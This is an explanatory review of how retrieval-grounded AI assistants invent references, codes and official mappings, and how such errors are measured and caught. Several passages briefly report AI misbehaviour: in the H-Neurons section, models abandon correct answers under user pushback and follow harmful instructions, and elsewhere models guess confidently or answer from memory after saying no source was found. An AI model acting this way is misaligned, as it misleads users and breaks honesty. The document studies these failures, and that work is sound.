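# Hallucinated citations and invented official mappings in retrieval-grounded assistants: detection and abstention

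## What counts as an invented reference or mapping

A retrieval-grounded assistant is a program that answers questions by searching a collection of documents and having a language model write a response from the results, usually with citations. The citations are valuable because they let a reader check the answer against its source. Sometimes, though, the cited document does not exist, or it exists but does not support the claim. Assistants make similar errors with codes and cross-references, such as giving the number of a rule that does not exist or reporting that an authority has linked two rules when it has not.

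### How a retrieval-grounded assistant works

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. Given a question, it writes a likely continuation, and further training makes those continuations useful as answers. A model's parametric memory is whatever it can reproduce from training alone. This memory contains no catalogue of sources, so the model generates a title, page number or code the same way it generates any other text.

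Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes how a retrieval-grounded assistant usually produces citations. When the user asks a question, the system searches an index for relevant texts and gives each result a label, such as R1 or R2. It then gives the model a prompt containing the passages, the question, and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model drafts a sentence and attaches a label to it. In more careful designs, ordinary code then confirms that every label belongs to a passage the search returned before turning the labels into references.

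A model given retrieved passages can still draw on its parametric memory. It is still predicting text, so it can attach a label to the wrong sentence or write a reference that appears in none of the passages. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a bibliographic database may still corrupt the records while processing search results. The issue extends well beyond specialist software. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes retrieval and web search as standard at all the major language model providers.

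### Six kinds of error

It is worth keeping six errors apart, because a check that catches one of them can miss the next.

| Error | What exists | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | At most some fragments, such as a journal's name | The source itself |
| Wrong details | The source | Its author, title, year or identifier |
| Unsupported citation | The source | Its support for the claim |
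| Nonexistent code | The register of codes | The entry |
| Misassigned code | The entry | Its fit to the case at hand |
| Invented mapping | Often both entries | The claim that a responsible body linked them |

Fabricated references usually look plausible because each part looks right alone, even though the combination matches no publication. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), a study of four models, reports several patterns found by manual inspection. Some references paired a well-known journal or conference with a title it never published. Others combined surnames from the right field into an author list that no paper has, or carried a correctly formatted DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article) that led to no article. Some titles were so close to those of real papers that they seemed familiar.

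Rao and colleagues count a dead web link as hallucinated only if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, has no copy of the page from any date. If a copy exists, the page was once real and the link is merely stale. The test can mislabel stale links as hallucinated because the archive never captured some real pages. By this measure, the share of hallucinated links across ten systems, which newer models have since overtaken, ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13% for the deep-research agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

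A reference with wrong details cites a real work inaccurately. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of the references in survey papers about AI, found 41 real works cited with a faulty identifier, and in 30 of those cases the identifier led to a different work. Earlier studies surveyed in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that when models cite a real paper, they get the title right most often and the DOI least often. But a model may not be the cause of the error. One reference in the re-audit credited a 2023 *Nature* feature to "Jo, A.", apparently a garbled form of the name of its illustrator, Pawel Jońca, which looks like a mistake by software that harvests bibliographic data.

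Auditors disagree about when a reference with errors counts as fabricated. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if no such paper is found, or if a similar paper exists but at least two key details, such as title, authors, venue or page numbers, match no reliable source. The re-audit found a well-known paper cited with an altered title and the wrong given name for its first author, but did not count the reference as fabricated. It might well have counted under the rule in *HalluCitation Matters*. Rates from different audits are therefore hard to compare, even if they covered the same papers.

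An unsupported citation is harder to find, because the source exists and its details may all be correct. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort such citations into nine categories and provide 1,453 correct and incorrect examples. In one, the source reports side effects in 30% of participants but the citing sentence says 50%. In another, a finding about Twitter becomes a claim about all online social media. Sometimes the source supports half of the sentence and is irrelevant to the rest. An invented quotation from a real document is also an unsupported citation. These errors predate AI assistants. A 2015 review of the medical literature, which Liu and colleagues cite, estimated a quotation error rate of 25.4%, with about half of the errors major.

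Assistants can also invent or misuse codes from an official register, a list in which every entry has an identifier and a fixed meaning. One such register is ICD-10-CM, which American hospitals use to record diagnoses. In it, C61 stands for prostate cancer and K59.00 for constipation. Looking up a code exposes an identifier that is missing from the list, but not a valid code in the wrong patient's record. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) tests models on hospital discharge summaries, which need almost 13 codes on average. The coder has to separate diagnoses that the rules make reportable from background history that is not reportable, so a summary can mention a condition whose code should not appear in the record.

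A mapping links entries in two classifications or two sets of rules. It is official if a body responsible for at least one of them issued it. An invented mapping is one that someone presents as official although no such body issued it. The entries it links may both be real.

*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of hospital records, shows how official mappings and estimates can end up side by side. It discarded every code that the language model proposed from SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms, and looked for an exact name match in the published edition. For diagnoses without one, it used the published map from ICD-10-CM to SNOMED CT. If that also failed, it accepted a nearly identical name. As a last resort, it compared numerical representations of the names and took the closest concept, provided the similarity was at least 0.70 for a diagnosis. Every route ends in a real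 SNOMED CT code, but only one uses a published map. Anyone who later takes two codes from the same record and calls the pair an official mapping could therefore be inventing that mapping, even though both codes are real.

### A fictional example: Article 12 and Standard S

In a fictional example, a company's assistant searches three documents. The first is a regulation, whose Article 12 requires firms to keep records of who has used their computer systems. The second is the regulator's guidance on that regulation. The third is a private consultant's table, which pairs articles of the regulation with controls from Standard S, a published list of numbered security measures. The consultant pairs Article 12 with S-4.2, the standard's control on access logs. The regulator has never linked the regulation to Standard S.

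A user asks which control of Standard S the regulator maps to Article 12. The question presupposes that the mapping exists, and a cooperative assistant will tend to supply one.

One bad answer is that the regulator maps Article 12 to control S-7.3. Standard S has no control S-7.3, although the number follows the pattern of the real ones. Anyone with a copy of the standard can find the error in a minute, but a reader with only the three documents could not, because the standard is not among them.

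Another bad answer cites "Annex C of the regulator's guidance" as the source of the mapping. The guidance is real but has no annexes. A program that checks only whether the cited document exists would accept this reference, so it must also check that the cited part exists.

The third bad answer is that the regulator maps Article 12 to S-4.2. The article and the control both exist, and a document in the collection pairs them, so only the attribution to the regulator is false. S-4.2 may be a sensible choice for the company, but if the company tells an inspector that it followed the regulator's mapping, it will have no such mapping to show.

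A good answer would be something like "These documents contain no mapping from Article 12 to Standard S by the regulator. A consultant's table suggests S-4.2, but that is the consultant's view and not an official mapping." This is an abstention because the assistant doesn't present any control as the regulator's choice, but the user still gets the useful part of what the search found. The answer is limited to the three documents the assistant has seen, since their contents can't establish that no mapping exists anywhere. A system could also label the consultant's table as advisory and add an absence marker, a fixed output that other software can read as "no answer found".

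### Invented references in print and in court

Sakai and colleagues measured how often hallucinated references appear in published research. They extracted more than 740,000 references from all 17,842 papers, including workshop papers, in the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They then used software to select references that mentioned these conferences or the preprint server arXiv and compare their titles with bibliographic databases. The software flagged a reference if no title in the databases was at least 90% similar. The three researchers checked the 2,950 papers with flagged references by hand, stopping at the first hallucinated reference in each.

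They found 20 affected papers in 2024, or 0.28% of the total, and 275 in 2025, or 2.59%. At EMNLP 2025, the last conference in the set, the share was 3.70%. These are lower bounds, since the software covered only some references and the checkers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. About two thirds of the affected papers had just one or two flagged references among dozens of sound ones, which helps explain how they got past reviewers.

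Sakai and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a count of AI use. Google Scholar listed a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper, and an author could have copied the entry from there in good faith. But ordinary database errors are an old problem, so they don't easily explain a rise from 20 papers to 275 in one year. The numbers have also risen in other fields. In biomedicine, a *Lancet* study summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found a fabricated reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026. At SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

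Tay attributes almost all such fabrications to people asking for references from general-purpose chatbots that had no search behind them. A trademark dispute in Pennsylvania suggests that users can also get into trouble with products built around a database of real documents. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (2026), Judge Kearney ordered a New York lawyer on January 26, 2026 to pay $4,000 from her own funds over a brief with at least eight defective citations, which she had not checked herself. She swore that a law clerk at her firm had done the research mainly with Lexis+ AI and Protégé, two AI products from the legal database company LexisNexis. The judge made no finding on which tool produced which error.

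According to the order, the eight authorities did not stand for the propositions the lawyers attached to them, came from the wrong jurisdictions, or included inaccurate quotations. By the definitions above, these are mostly unsupported citations. Opposing counsel had already caught one, which quoted words that do not appear in the real 1957 Pennsylvania decision it cited. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) described the eight as "false, hallucinated case citations", and Kearney wrote of "fake opinions", so a reader would naturally assume that the cases never existed.

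## Why models write references that do not exist

A language model trained only on accurate text would still invent references, because many facts appear too rarely for it to learn and the usual tests reward a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance. Researchers have also begun to find the parts of a model that influence whether it answers or declines, though mostly in small models.

### Facts too rare to learn

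In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true.

Their proof concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn spelling from patterns in text, but a person's name gives no clue to their date of birth. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

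The central quantity is the singleton rate, the share of training examples about something the text covers exactly once. Suppose the training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Six give Albert Einstein's, two give a minor politician's, and the last two are about two people who appear once each. The singleton rate is the share of statements, so it is 2 out of 10, or 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once.

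This rate estimates how often new text will concern someone missing from the training text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a large sample of statements concern people who appear only once, then roughly a fifth of further statements will concern people who have not appeared at all. A base model has learned that a date follows "was born on", so it writes a date for these people too. With 365 dates to choose from, it is nearly always wrong. The errors therefore fall mainly on facts absent from the training text, and the model may well have memorised facts it saw only once.

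The full bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the model produces the outputs to which it gives a probability above 1/E, taken together, and how often those outputs occur in real text. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%.

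With 100 million statements about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With 1 million statements, this minimum falls to just under 8%. With 10,000, the third term alone exceeds 90 points, so the result is negative and uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate, given enough data, is no higher than about the singleton rate, so the minimum is not far from the lowest error rate that calibrated models can achieve.

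The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way, and that these answers are random and independent of each other. It also assumes that users ask about the same things the training text covers, in the same proportions. Real training text contains false statements and states facts in many different ways, and both would tend to raise the error rate.

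Calibration is the condition that matters most for assistants. A program that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is poorly calibrated (its δ is large) because real text usually gives the date. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, so the base model must make errors. Post-training can move δ away from zero again. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else.

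Many details in a reference are like birthdays, in that they can't be worked out from other facts. A paper's subject gives some hint of its title, and its field narrows down the journals, but neither reveals the second author's initials, the page numbers or the digits of the DOI. A little-read paper may also appear in only one or two reference lists, which gives a model little chance to learn these details. For example, Kalai's 2001 doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University is titled "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". GPT-4o, without web search, named the right university but gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year as 2002. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each gave another title, year and university, all wrong.

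The theorem applies only loosely because titles are far from random. For medical codes, rarity is only weakly linked to invention.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline whenever it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average.

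If two models have the same knowledge, but one declines when it is unsure and the other guesses, the guesser will score higher on a test that gives no more credit for declining than for a wrong answer. A developer who goes by the scores will prefer the guesser, even though it makes more false statements. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer with invented details. The researchers propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question.

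A retrieval-grounded assistant has the same incentive to guess as a model that works from memory. If its search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better than reporting the failed search.

The argument shows what a test-taker should do to get the highest score, but it can't settle how much of the guessing in real models comes from grading, which is an empirical question. Still, the effect of grading has since become central to the paper's case, as reflected in the title of the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations".

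### How often models invent references from memory

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt named a field and a representative paper, and asked for 10, 20 or 30 references. The models returned about 332,000 usable references. Software searched for each title in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, then in Google Scholar, and finally on the open web. It marked a reference as invalid unless it found a title more than 90% similar. The researchers manually checked 400 of the references marked invalid and agreed with the software on 392.

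Half of all the references were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct, and was 21.84% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.92% for GPT-5 and 59.47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even DeepSeek, the best model, was unreliable in some fields. Its rate was 2.6% in computer vision but 52.5% in the catch-all category "other computer science".

The experiment did not allow the models to abstain. The prompt required exactly the requested number of references and prohibited an empty list, so a model that ran out of real papers had to invent some or break the rules. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of rates in everyday use. The test was lenient in comparing only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would pass. All 13 models were released between December 2024 and September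 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

In half of the runs, the researchers switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning. The average rate barely changed, from 52.65% to 54.78%, and GPT-5 got worse, from 42.54% to 58.97%. The researchers reached the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, whose settings may not have given the models the search tools that vendors build into their own products, so these results don't show that search is useless.

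References with recent dates were more often invented. Of those dated 2000, 27.61% were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. New papers have had less time to be mentioned elsewhere, and papers published after developers collected a model's training text are not in it. When Xu and colleagues ran the same prompt again, famous papers, such as the one that introduced the image-analysis network U-Net, came up repeatedly, while the invented titles mostly changed. Both patterns fit the idea that models invent references where the training text rarely mentions the real papers, but the researchers did not test this directly by counting how often each paper occurs in that text.

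Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected about 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics from nine open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and checked each part of a reference separately. When asked for 15 references at a time, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gave the right authors in 13.1% of them, the right journal or conference in 38.6%, the right title in 40.2%, the right year in 40.6% and the right DOI in 53.5%. Only 8.0% of its references were correct in every part.

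Author names were the least accurate part of the references in all nine models. Earlier studies had found that DOIs were the least accurate, but those studies looked at references to real papers, whereas Chen and colleagues counted every reference the models produced. Citation style made no measurable difference to accuracy, but longer lists were less accurate because accuracy dropped sharply after the first two references. The models may have listed the papers they could recall best first.

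### Recognising a name without having the answer

Rare facts and bad incentives explain why models invent answers in general, but not why a model declines one question and makes up an answer to a very similar one. To study this, researchers break a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to occur with a recognisable concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. A feature that is more active before wrong answers can help predict them, but to show that it helps cause them, researchers have to strengthen or weaken it while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

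In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to become active whenever a user asks a question, so the model declines by default. Features for familiar people and topics suppress this group, which allows the model to answer. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised and declined to answer. They then artificially activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and the model named a sport, apparently at random.

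A model can give a false answer when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the particular fact requested. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known entity" features were active, though less so than for Jordan, and they were inhibiting the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed these "known entity" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study and is less famous than Karpathy.

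The paper in the Karpathy answer is real, but the answer gets details wrong. The same failure could plausibly produce a fabricated reference too. Once a model has started to answer, it has to give some title, and if it doesn't know the right one, it can at best give a plausible one.

These results are causal, but they come from a handful of prompts in one model. Lindsey and colleagues had to push the features well beyond their natural level to get interesting effects. To their surprise, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They think they have found only part of the mechanism.

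Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar with a larger set of questions. They used Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They called a basketball player, film, city or song "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. One feature responded almost only to known names, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and another almost only to unknown ones, such as the made-up *20 Angry Men*.

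The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined nearly all of them. When they removed the "unknown" feature from the model's weights, it declined far fewer than usual. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect, but in one example it led the model to give a date of birth for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The researchers had found both features in the base model, so post-training appears to have built on a distinction already present there.

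Ferrando and colleagues also report that in Gemma 2B IT, an older chat model, one feature tended to differ in strength before right and wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, a test based on this feature would pick out the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The feature therefore helps predict errors, but this result doesn't prove that it causes them.

### The search for hallucination neurons

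In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons, the units inside a model that each compute one number at every step, that are linked to wrong answers. They searched six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked a model each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell the wrong answers from the right ones using the activity of as few neurons as possible.

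The classifiers used fewer than 0.1% of each model's neurons and were right about new trivia answers 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. Most of them also worked on questions about invented things, such as a medicine with a made-up name, but for Llama 3.1 8B the selected neurons did worse on these questions than the random ones. The same classifiers had some success on the base models too, which suggests that the pattern arises in pretraining. These tests measured only prediction, so they don't show whether the neurons cause hallucinations.

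Gao and colleagues also turned the selected neurons up and down. Turning them up generally made the models more compliant. The models more readily accepted false premises, abandoned correct answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. This shows that the neurons have a causal effect on compliance. Answering a question with a false premise is one form of invention, but the experiment did not show that turning the neurons down would reduce mistakes on ordinary questions of fact.

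Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined the claim with Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. The neurons they selected again predicted wrong answers, very well for biomedical questions but only modestly for questions that people had typed into a search engine. But there was little special about those particular neurons. Of the 22 selected in Gemma, 19 closely tracked the activity of at least one neuron outside the selection. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the resulting sets of neurons only partly overlapped, and no neuron was selected for all three collections of questions.

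The interventions are harder to interpret. When Cavus and colleagues switched off the selected neurons in Gemma, its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%. They take this as confirmation of a causal effect, and the drop is statistically significant. But if the selected neurons caused hallucination, switching them off should have raised accuracy. One possible explanation is that the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model that declined more often would have scored lower. Cavus and colleagues also did not check whether the intervention damaged the model's general abilities. H-Neurons therefore predict hallucination, but the evidence that hallucination is located in them is weak.

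Chen and colleagues used a related method to look for neurons behind invented references, but only in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They began by training classifiers on the model's internal activity, one for each part of a reference. Given one right and one wrong example of its own part, such as two titles, a classifier identified the wrong one 81% to 92% of the time. On any other part, it did little better or worse than chance. This model therefore seems to have no general internal sign that a reference is wrong, and to represent an error in the title differently from an error in the year.

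They then selected the neurons that best predicted errors in each part, from 30 for DOIs to 224 for titles, out of almost 1.8 million. To avoid selecting neurons by chance, they kept only those that turned up in more than 12 of 20 repeated searches. They had the model write new references with these neurons switched off or amplified fourfold. The table gives the percentage of references in which each part was correct.

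| Part | Model unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Journal or conference | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Suppressing the neurons helped with titles and authors, made almost no difference to DOIs, and made years and journals worse, although according to the paper's abstract it improves performance across fields. Each test covered only about 100 references, so the gains for titles and authors amount to six or seven references each. The advantage over suppressing random neurons also narrowly missed statistical significance.

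Multiplying the neurons by four had a much larger effect, which Chen and colleagues regard as their clearest causal evidence. But their random control only switched neurons off and did not multiply them by four, so it is hard to know how much of the damage is specific to these neurons. Boosting the title neurons also cut the accuracy of DOIs from 54.6% to 2.4%, which looks more like a general breakdown than a tendency to invent titles. The experiment shows that these neurons affect what the model writes in a reference, but it is much weaker evidence that invention starts with them.

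### How models come to answer when they should abstain

A retrieval-grounded assistant can recognise every name in a question and still lack the answer because the passage it received doesn't contain it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation, among others, in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, some came with a passage that did not settle them, and some came with a set of documents that lacked a necessary one.

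Before a model starts to write, it scores every word or word fragment that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among openings that lead to an answer, such as "According to", and subtracted the highest score among those that lead to an abstention, such as "Insufficient evidence". A positive difference predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the difference matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

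The difference tended to be smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models contain some information about whether a question has an answer. But on average, the difference was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions. In these cases, this signal was often present but too weak to change the outcome.

To see why, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's components. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while also applying pressure to open all the gates or shut them all. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this pressure, between 2.0% and 11.8% of the total, depending on the model. Components that promote answering were concentrated in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining mostly came later and were often too weak to reverse the lead that answering had already built up.

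Nguyen and colleagues tested this causally by amplifying the components. Moderately amplifying the abstaining components lowered the answer-when-absent rate, the share of unanswerable questions that the models were about to answer, from 29.6% to 19.7%. But it raised the false abstention rate, the share of answerable questions they were about to decline, from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effects, and at extreme strengths it almost eliminated false abstentions. But even a thousandfold boost to the abstaining components did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

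When the researchers removed the answering components, though, far more decisions flipped from abstaining to answering than the other way round. These components therefore do more than switch answering on. They seem to help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so a model without them makes worse decisions overall.

The researchers trained a small classifier to decide from the activity of these components whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference, and it cut the false abstention rate from 32.0% to 12.7%. The approach also improved decisions in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

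Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have an answer. Most requests for references have an answer, including a request for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who has written several.

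## What retrieval prevents and what it leaves

Retrieval reduces the need for models to recall rare details from memory, which is a main cause of invented references. If the search returns a paper's record, the model only has to copy the title and DOI. Yet Xu and colleagues found that web search had no consistent effect on how often models invented references, and commercial products with search still link to pages that seem never to have existed. Much depends on how the assistant gets from the search results to the final reference.

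### Where invention can enter

The first weak point is the search, which may miss the source. The model then has only unhelpful passages, its parametric memory and an instruction to cite something. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a 2025 test of legal research products, ChatGPT reported on eight of about 200 questions that it could not find the right documents. Sometimes it said it had not found a particular judgment or law but answered from its own knowledge anyway. That statement warns the reader, but without it an answer from memory looks the same as one based on a source.

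Even when the search succeeds, the model may write the reference itself, and a year or page number imperfectly recalled from training can replace the one in the search result. Alternatively, the model can output only a pointer, the number of a retrieved passage, and ordinary software can print the reference.

A model can also write a claim from memory and then cite a passage that seems to match. A 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues, as summarised by Rao and colleagues, found that up to 57% of citations in retrieval-grounded answers arose this way. Such a citation may be right, but the model did not get the claim from the passage. Asking models to cite as they write does not solve this problem. In another comparison that Rao and colleagues summarise, human raters found hallucination rates of 41% when models cited as they wrote and 37% when they added citations afterwards.

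### The right paper with the wrong details

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested how well models give a paper's details when they can search for them. BibTeX is a file format that stores each part of a reference, such as the year or the page range, in its own field. The researchers identified 931 papers by title and author and asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to write a BibTeX entry for each. The papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The models searched the web when writing 97.4% of the entries.

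They got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were right in every field. Only 1.8% of fields had made-up content, while 10.1% were missing and most of the other errors were partly correct values. These results are far better than the results from memory in the previous section, though the task was easier because the user had supplied the title of a real paper.

Accuracy depended heavily on how well known the paper was. The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy on page numbers fell from 93.2% for highly cited papers to 41.4% for recent ones. If the models copied details from search results, a paper's fame should matter much less. The researchers conclude that a model often finds the right paper and then reconstructs its details from memory.

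They could not observe this directly, because the vendors' search tools don't show whether a field came from a web page or from memory. Search engines may also index new papers slowly, which would explain part of the drop. Accuracy on the recent papers also varied by product. Gemini still got 83.4% of fields right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude.

The researchers also built a tool, clibib, that fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases without using a model. In one set-up, GPT-5 and Claude could call the tool while they searched. This raised their field accuracy from 80.9% to 85.3%, but they also introduced errors into 4.8% of previously correct fields. In the other set-up, software fetched the record after the model had written its entry, and the model then used it to revise the entry. Accuracy across all three models rose to 91.5% for fields and 78.3% for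 complete entries, and the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of previously correct fields.

The researchers attribute the better result to separating search from revision. But the second set-up also seems to have had an easier lookup. According to the published algorithm, it started from the link or DOI in the benchmark's own data, whereas in the first set-up the model had to find the identifier itself. A user who knows only a title would not have that link or DOI. Even with it, more than a fifth of the revised entries contained an error, partly because the databases lacked some of the papers.

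### Links to pages that never existed

Rao and colleagues studied web links, which a model can also type or copy. Their first data set contains answers from ten systems to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They give its size as 53,090 links, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number may include links from 13 other systems in the same benchmark, which they left out of the analysis.

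Their software requested each page and counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine had no copy. It did not count a page as dead if the site refused access, since many publishers block automated requests.

| System | Links | Dead (%) | Dead and never archived (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
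| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 |

Two of the systems are deep research agents, which run many searches in a row and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the combined figure mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than the average model with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend parts of real addresses into new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has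 opened. They could not check either idea without access to the systems' internals.

They also treat dead links with an archived copy as a sign that the system did search, but used an outdated index. For the four GPT models with ordinary search, none of the roughly 110 dead links had an archived copy, which suggests that those addresses did not come from search results. This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, because a model could also reproduce an old address from its training text.

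The second data set is larger, with 168,021 links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which answered 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Overall, 8.22% of the links were dead. The rate ranged from 4.20% for Gemini to 9.38% for Claude, and from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Rao and colleagues do not report how many of these dead links were invented, and they took the links from the search tools' results rather than from the text of the answers. The 8.22% is therefore better evidence of stale search results than of invention by the models.

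The estimates of invented links, which range from 3% to 13%, could be too high or too low. Rao and colleagues call them conservative lower bounds, but a real page missing from the archive can be mistaken for an invented one, which raises the estimates. Archive coverage is uneven, so this error could affect some subjects or languages more than others. Other errors lower the estimates. For example, some websites show an ordinary page for any address, so an invented link can appear to work. Any check against an incomplete collection can mistake real items for invented ones. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the reported hallucination rate in law also depends on the coverage of the reference database.

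### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues turned their method into a small program, urlhealth, that a model can call while it works. It labels each link as live, dead but once real, probably hallucinated, or unknown. The model can then replace the bad links and check again. The researchers tested this on 435 of the expert questions.

In the final answers, the share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, benefited less. It called the checker but kept proposing links the checker had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still did not resolve.

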